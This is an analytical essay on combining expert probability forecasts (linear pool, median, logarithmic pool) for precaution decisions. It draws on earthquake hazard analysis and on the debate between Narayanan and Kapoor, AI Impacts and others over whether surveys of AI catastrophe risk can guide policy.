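Suppose a precaution costs c and is certain to prevent a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected loss without the precaution is pL. Buying the precaution pays when pL is greater than c, or equivalently when

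p > c/L.

In the earlier example of a $1 million precaution against a $20 million loss, the threshold is 5%.

Now suppose a decision-maker thinks that one of two camps is right. She gives the high camp, which forecasts h, a chance w of being the right one, and the low camp forecasts l. Her expected loss without the precaution is

w × hL + (1 − w) × lL = (wh + (1 − w)l) × L.

The expression in brackets is the linear pool, where w is the weight on the high camp. Her expected loss depends only on this weighted average, so she has no reason to use the median or the logarithmic pool.

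She often doesn't need an exact value for w, the weight on the high camp. If the low camp says 0.1% and the high camp says 30%, the linear pool is above 5% whenever w is above about 16%. To tell whether the pool is above 5%, she only has to judge whether the high camp has at least about a one in six chance of being right.

Many decisions are also the same under every pooling rule. The next table applies different thresholds to the example panel, with the zeros set to one in a million for the logarithmic pool.

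| Threshold c/L | Linear pool (11.1%) | Median (0.55%) | Logarithmic pool (0.26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 0.5% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| 5% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 15% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. If a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to q, it is worth buying when (p − q)L is greater than c, where L is the loss from a catastrophe. Surveys usually ask only for p, so even a perfectly accurate answer leaves the decision-maker without q.

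We also don't know which precautions respondents assume when they give p. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that forecasters can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, since companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Someone might answer 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly, and a government would misunderstand her if it took that answer to mean regulation was unnecessary.

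### When the average is the wrong probability

The argument for the linear pool assumes that the answers come from rival theories, one of which is right. If the forecasters have interpreted the same evidence with random errors, the high answers are high partly because of those errors. In the earlier example, such errors turned a correct answer of 1% into a linear pool of 4.6%, so a decision-maker with a threshold of 2% would buy a precaution that wasn't worth its price. Her expected loss still depends on the probability in the same way, but the average of the answers is no longer the right probability to use.

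Shared evidence can also distort the weights. If five people in a camp all got their opinion from the same book, the camp has only one independent argument, so its size is a poor guide to w.

The linear pool also depends heavily on the accuracy of the highest answers. If the high camp's 30% should be 3%, the equally weighted pool falls from 15.05% to 1.55%, below the 5% threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that high probabilities of AI catastrophe are overestimates. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. They add that an uncertain forecaster will report the high end of her range, because the log score heavily penalizes forecasts that turn out to be far too low. This last reason is weaker because, as they say in a footnote, under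 a proper score she does best by reporting the mean of her range, which is the number a decision-maker needs.

They also argue that nobody could detect such overestimates from a track record. They imagine two forecasters who always know an event's exact probability, one of whom never answers below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

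These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either score. It takes even fewer events to show that someone is wrong to give 1% to events that really have a one in a million chance. If her forecasts were right, about three in 300 such events would happen, but almost certainly none will. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic about tail risks that come up hundreds of times, but this doesn't help us test forecasts of human extinction.

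The threshold argument also gives strange results when L is enormous. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion, and the analyst values human extinction at $10 million for each of 8 billion people. The threshold is then one in 80 million. Even the lowest positive answer on the example panel, 0.01%, is 8,000 times as high, so the precaution is worthwhile under every pool that avoids the veto. If the analyst also counts everyone who might ever live, L becomes so large that almost any precaution looks worthwhile at almost any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite.

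However, a huge L also magnifies the expected harm from side effects. If the $1 billion precaution inadvertently raised the chance of extinction by one in ten million, the expected harm would be $8 billion. The most important question is then whether the precaution raises or lowers the risk overall, and we can't determine that from a pooled value of p. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

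### How earthquake engineers faced the same choice

Earthquake engineers have long argued about whether to use the mean or a percentile of experts' estimates. Their method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, estimates the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength within a given period. According to *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023), fully testing the models would take thousands of years of data, but historical records often cover only a few centuries. Engineers therefore rely on experts to judge rival models.

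Seismic hazard analysts arrange their models in a logic tree, where each set of branches represents a choice, for example between theories of how shaking weakens with distance. The branches in a set have weights that add to 1. Each path through the tree produces a hazard curve, which gives the annual probability of exceeding each strength of shaking. The mean curve averages these probabilities by weight, so it is a linear pool. A fractile curve follows a chosen percentile of the weighted probabilities, such as the 50th (the median) or the 85th.

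*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire et al., 2005) argues that anyone who needs a single curve for a decision should always use the mean, partly because it fits cost-benefit analysis. *Against fractiles* (Musson, 2005) also argues for using the mean.

A US expert panel had already found a more specific problem with fractiles. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* explains that they depend on how an analyst divides her uncertainty between chance and ignorance, which is largely arbitrary. Suppose a seismologist thinks there is a 10% chance that an undiscovered fault lies under a site. If the fault exists, there is a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake this year, and if it doesn't, there is no risk. She could express these beliefs as a single model with a 1% chance of an earthquake, or as two branches, one at 10% with a weight of 0.1 and one at 0% with a weight of 0.9.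 The mean is 1% either way, but the median is 1% with the single model and 0% with the two branches.

Other specialists prefer to describe the hazard with percentiles. Marzocchi and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Abrahamson and Bommer as an example, and Zanetti and colleagues report that Bommer later argued for using fractiles such as the 85th or 90th. One reason is that, as with the coins, the same unknown model applies to a site year after year, so the mean will almost never equal the true long-run frequency. A range of percentiles can show where that frequency probably lies.

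A few unusual models can also dominate the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which presents results from a US hazard model, warns about this and maps the percentile at which the mean falls in each place. Specialists disagree about what the weights mean. Averaging the branches as probabilities assumes that the models don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether this holds in practice. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that such objections matter only if each weight is the probability that a model is true. Other specialists interpret a weight as the probability that a model is the one engineers should use.

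The two sides were partly answering different questions. An engineer choosing the strength of a wall needs a probability to base the decision on, and the case for using the mean is strong. A scientist testing a model against future earthquakes needs to know where the long-run frequency could lie, and relying on the mean alone can lead her to reject a good model. Marzocchi and colleagues don't object to using the mean as long as nobody mistakes it for the long-run frequency.

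The National Academies panel found that even a decision-maker should look beyond the mean in one situation, when the estimate may change during a building's life. Strengthening a finished building is expensive, while discovering that it is stronger than necessary saves little. Current disagreement among experts gives some idea of how far the estimate might move.

The same reasoning applies to the panel with five people at 0.1% and five at 30%. Suppose the decision-maker will learn within a year which camp is right, the disaster can't happen before then, and the precaution will still cost $1 million. If she buys it now, she pays $1 million. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that she will have to buy it and a 50% chance that she will face only the low camp's tiny risk, so her expected cost is about $510,000. Waiting is better, even though the linear pool is three times the threshold. If the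 price will rise to $4 million, waiting has an expected cost of about $2 million, and she should buy now. If all ten people had answered 15.05% and she expected to learn nothing new, she would have no reason to wait.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved from a median to a mean in its earthquake standards for nuclear plants. According to the commission's *Issue 199*, its older guide used a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that shaking would exceed the level a plant was designed for. That figure came from 29 existing sites, and by 2004 new models suggested it had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000. The commission's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) offers an alternative with a mean annual probability of 1 in 100,000. But this is the probability that a plant's structures begin to deform significantly, so the matching numbers don't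 make the two standards equally strict.

Practice in other fields is mixed. *Logic-trees*, the manual for the earthquake hazard modeling program OpenQuake, says the meaning of the branch weights has been intensely debated since 2005. The program calculates both means and percentiles.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing government policy on forecasts of AI risk, though they don't object in principle to making such forecasts as research or to giving probabilities to unique events. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject. A government that limits the open release of AI models burdens particular people and companies, and it owes them an explanation. An expert estimate of 5% doesn't provide one unless the experts can justify the number.

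Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases, theory and a forecaster's track record all fail to justify a probability of AI catastrophe. We can learn little from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody can model technological progress and governance the way physicists model an asteroid impact. And success in predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can predict human extinction.

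Pooling does not solve the problem either, because averaging can cancel errors that differ between people but not errors they share. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' answers, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Dietterich similarly doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully, and he would rather fund research into each risk.

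AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess anyway. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. The threshold formula makes that bet explicit. If a government rejects a fully effective precaution that costs 1% of the possible loss, it is acting as though the risk is below 1%, even if no official states a number. Critics can challenge a stated probability much more easily than one implied by a decision.

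AI Impacts doesn't think the survey answers are highly reliable, but it argues that they are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. It also notes that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey refuted this claim whether or not the researchers' probabilities are accurate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism doesn't apply here.

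Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasting tournaments could make such numbers more useful. They accept that long-range forecasts may be little better than chance, but they expect people who are good at updating short-range forecasts to help governments make small adjustments in time. They would combine long-range questions with questions about early warning signs that resolve within a few years, so that people who disagree about the distant future also make predictions that others can soon check.

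For questions that won't resolve in time, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which teams of skilled forecasters try to predict each other's median and receive a score within days. They call these scores imperfect proxies for accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the method could reward conformity. Now that the XPT's medians are public, future teams could score well by staying close to them, even if nobody has new evidence.

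The two sides reach different conclusions, but neither would be satisfied with a single pooled percentage. Karger and colleagues say that a bare probability persuades few people and that policymakers need explanations, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing the forecasters' reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a survey average can't justify a costly ban by itself. But unreliable probabilities are not evidence that the risk is low. Another reader of their essay observed that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high.

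They answer that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. This is a sensible default for bans, but it is a much weaker argument against funding safety research, which hardly restricts anyone. It is also harder to defend if the activity endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

### Reporting more than a single number

The simplest alternative to a single number is to publish the full distribution of answers. On the example panel, two people answered zero, three answered between 0.01% and 0.1%, one answered 1%, and four answered between 10% and 50%. The analyst can also report where the mean falls in that distribution, as OpenSHA does for earthquakes. On this panel, the mean is higher than seven of the ten answers and 20 times the median.

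Bates takes this approach to catastrophe from out-of-control AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He gives a best estimate of about 1.6% but prefers to show the whole distribution, because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. This warning is useful to readers who might mistake the mean for a typical value, but it doesn't change the argument for using the mean when someone must decide before learning more.

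Four of the ten panelists answered 10% or more. This would imply a 40% chance that the right probability is at least 10% only if all ten were equally likely to be right.

A decision-maker can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach philosophers call imprecise probability. The full example panel's answers range from 0% to 50%, so the expected loss in the $20 million example is between $0 and $10 million, while the precaution costs $1 million. The choice would be clear if the whole range were above or below the 5% threshold, but the range extends to both sides of it. This is still true after removing the two lowest and two highest answers, which narrows the range to 0.01% to 20%.

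She therefore needs an additional rule. If she wants to minimize the worst expected cost, she should buy the precaution, because $1 million is less than $10 million. But that worst case depends entirely on the one person who answered 50%.

Evidence also can't raise the bottom of a range that starts at zero, because a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' theorem. If a warning sign multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the top of the panel's range rises from 50% to 91%, but the bottom stays at 0%. If the bottom had been 0.01%, it would have risen to 0.1%.

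A third option is to report the share of experts above a decision threshold. On the example panel, five people are above 0.5%, four are above 5% and three are above 15%. These shares stay the same whether the lowest answers are zero or one in a trillion, so the analyst doesn't have to replace the zeros. With real surveys, she should avoid thresholds that are also popular answers, because "at least 5%" and "more than 5%" may give very different shares.

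The National Academies panel similarly proposed, for earthquakes, showing the decision-maker each expert's own mean, so that she could see how the decision would depend on which expert made it. In the $20 million example, four panelists would buy the precaution and six would not. She shouldn't simply follow the majority, though, because a majority vote gives the same result as comparing the median with the threshold, and so ignores how far above 5% the four panelists' probabilities are.

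Finally, the analyst can report a figure for each camp together with its reasons. If the low camp is everyone at 1% or below, its six members average 0.2%, and the four members of the high camp average 27.5%. Weighting the camps by size gives the overall mean of 11.1%, but readers can choose other weights after considering the arguments. The precaution is worth taking if the high camp has more than about an 18% chance of being right.

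Separate figures also make it clearer who is responsible for them. Zanetti and colleagues describe a "no one's model" problem in earthquake studies, where experts may agree that a combined result represents their group even though none of them believes it. Nobody on the example panel answered 11.1%, so nobody could be expected to defend that figure, while someone in each camp can explain why they put the risk far below 1% or far above 10% and what evidence would change their mind.

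The analyst still has to decide where to divide the camps. If she moves the person at 1% to the high camp, the camp means become 0.04% and 22.2%, and the high camp needs a 22% chance of being right, instead of 18%, for the same pooled probability.
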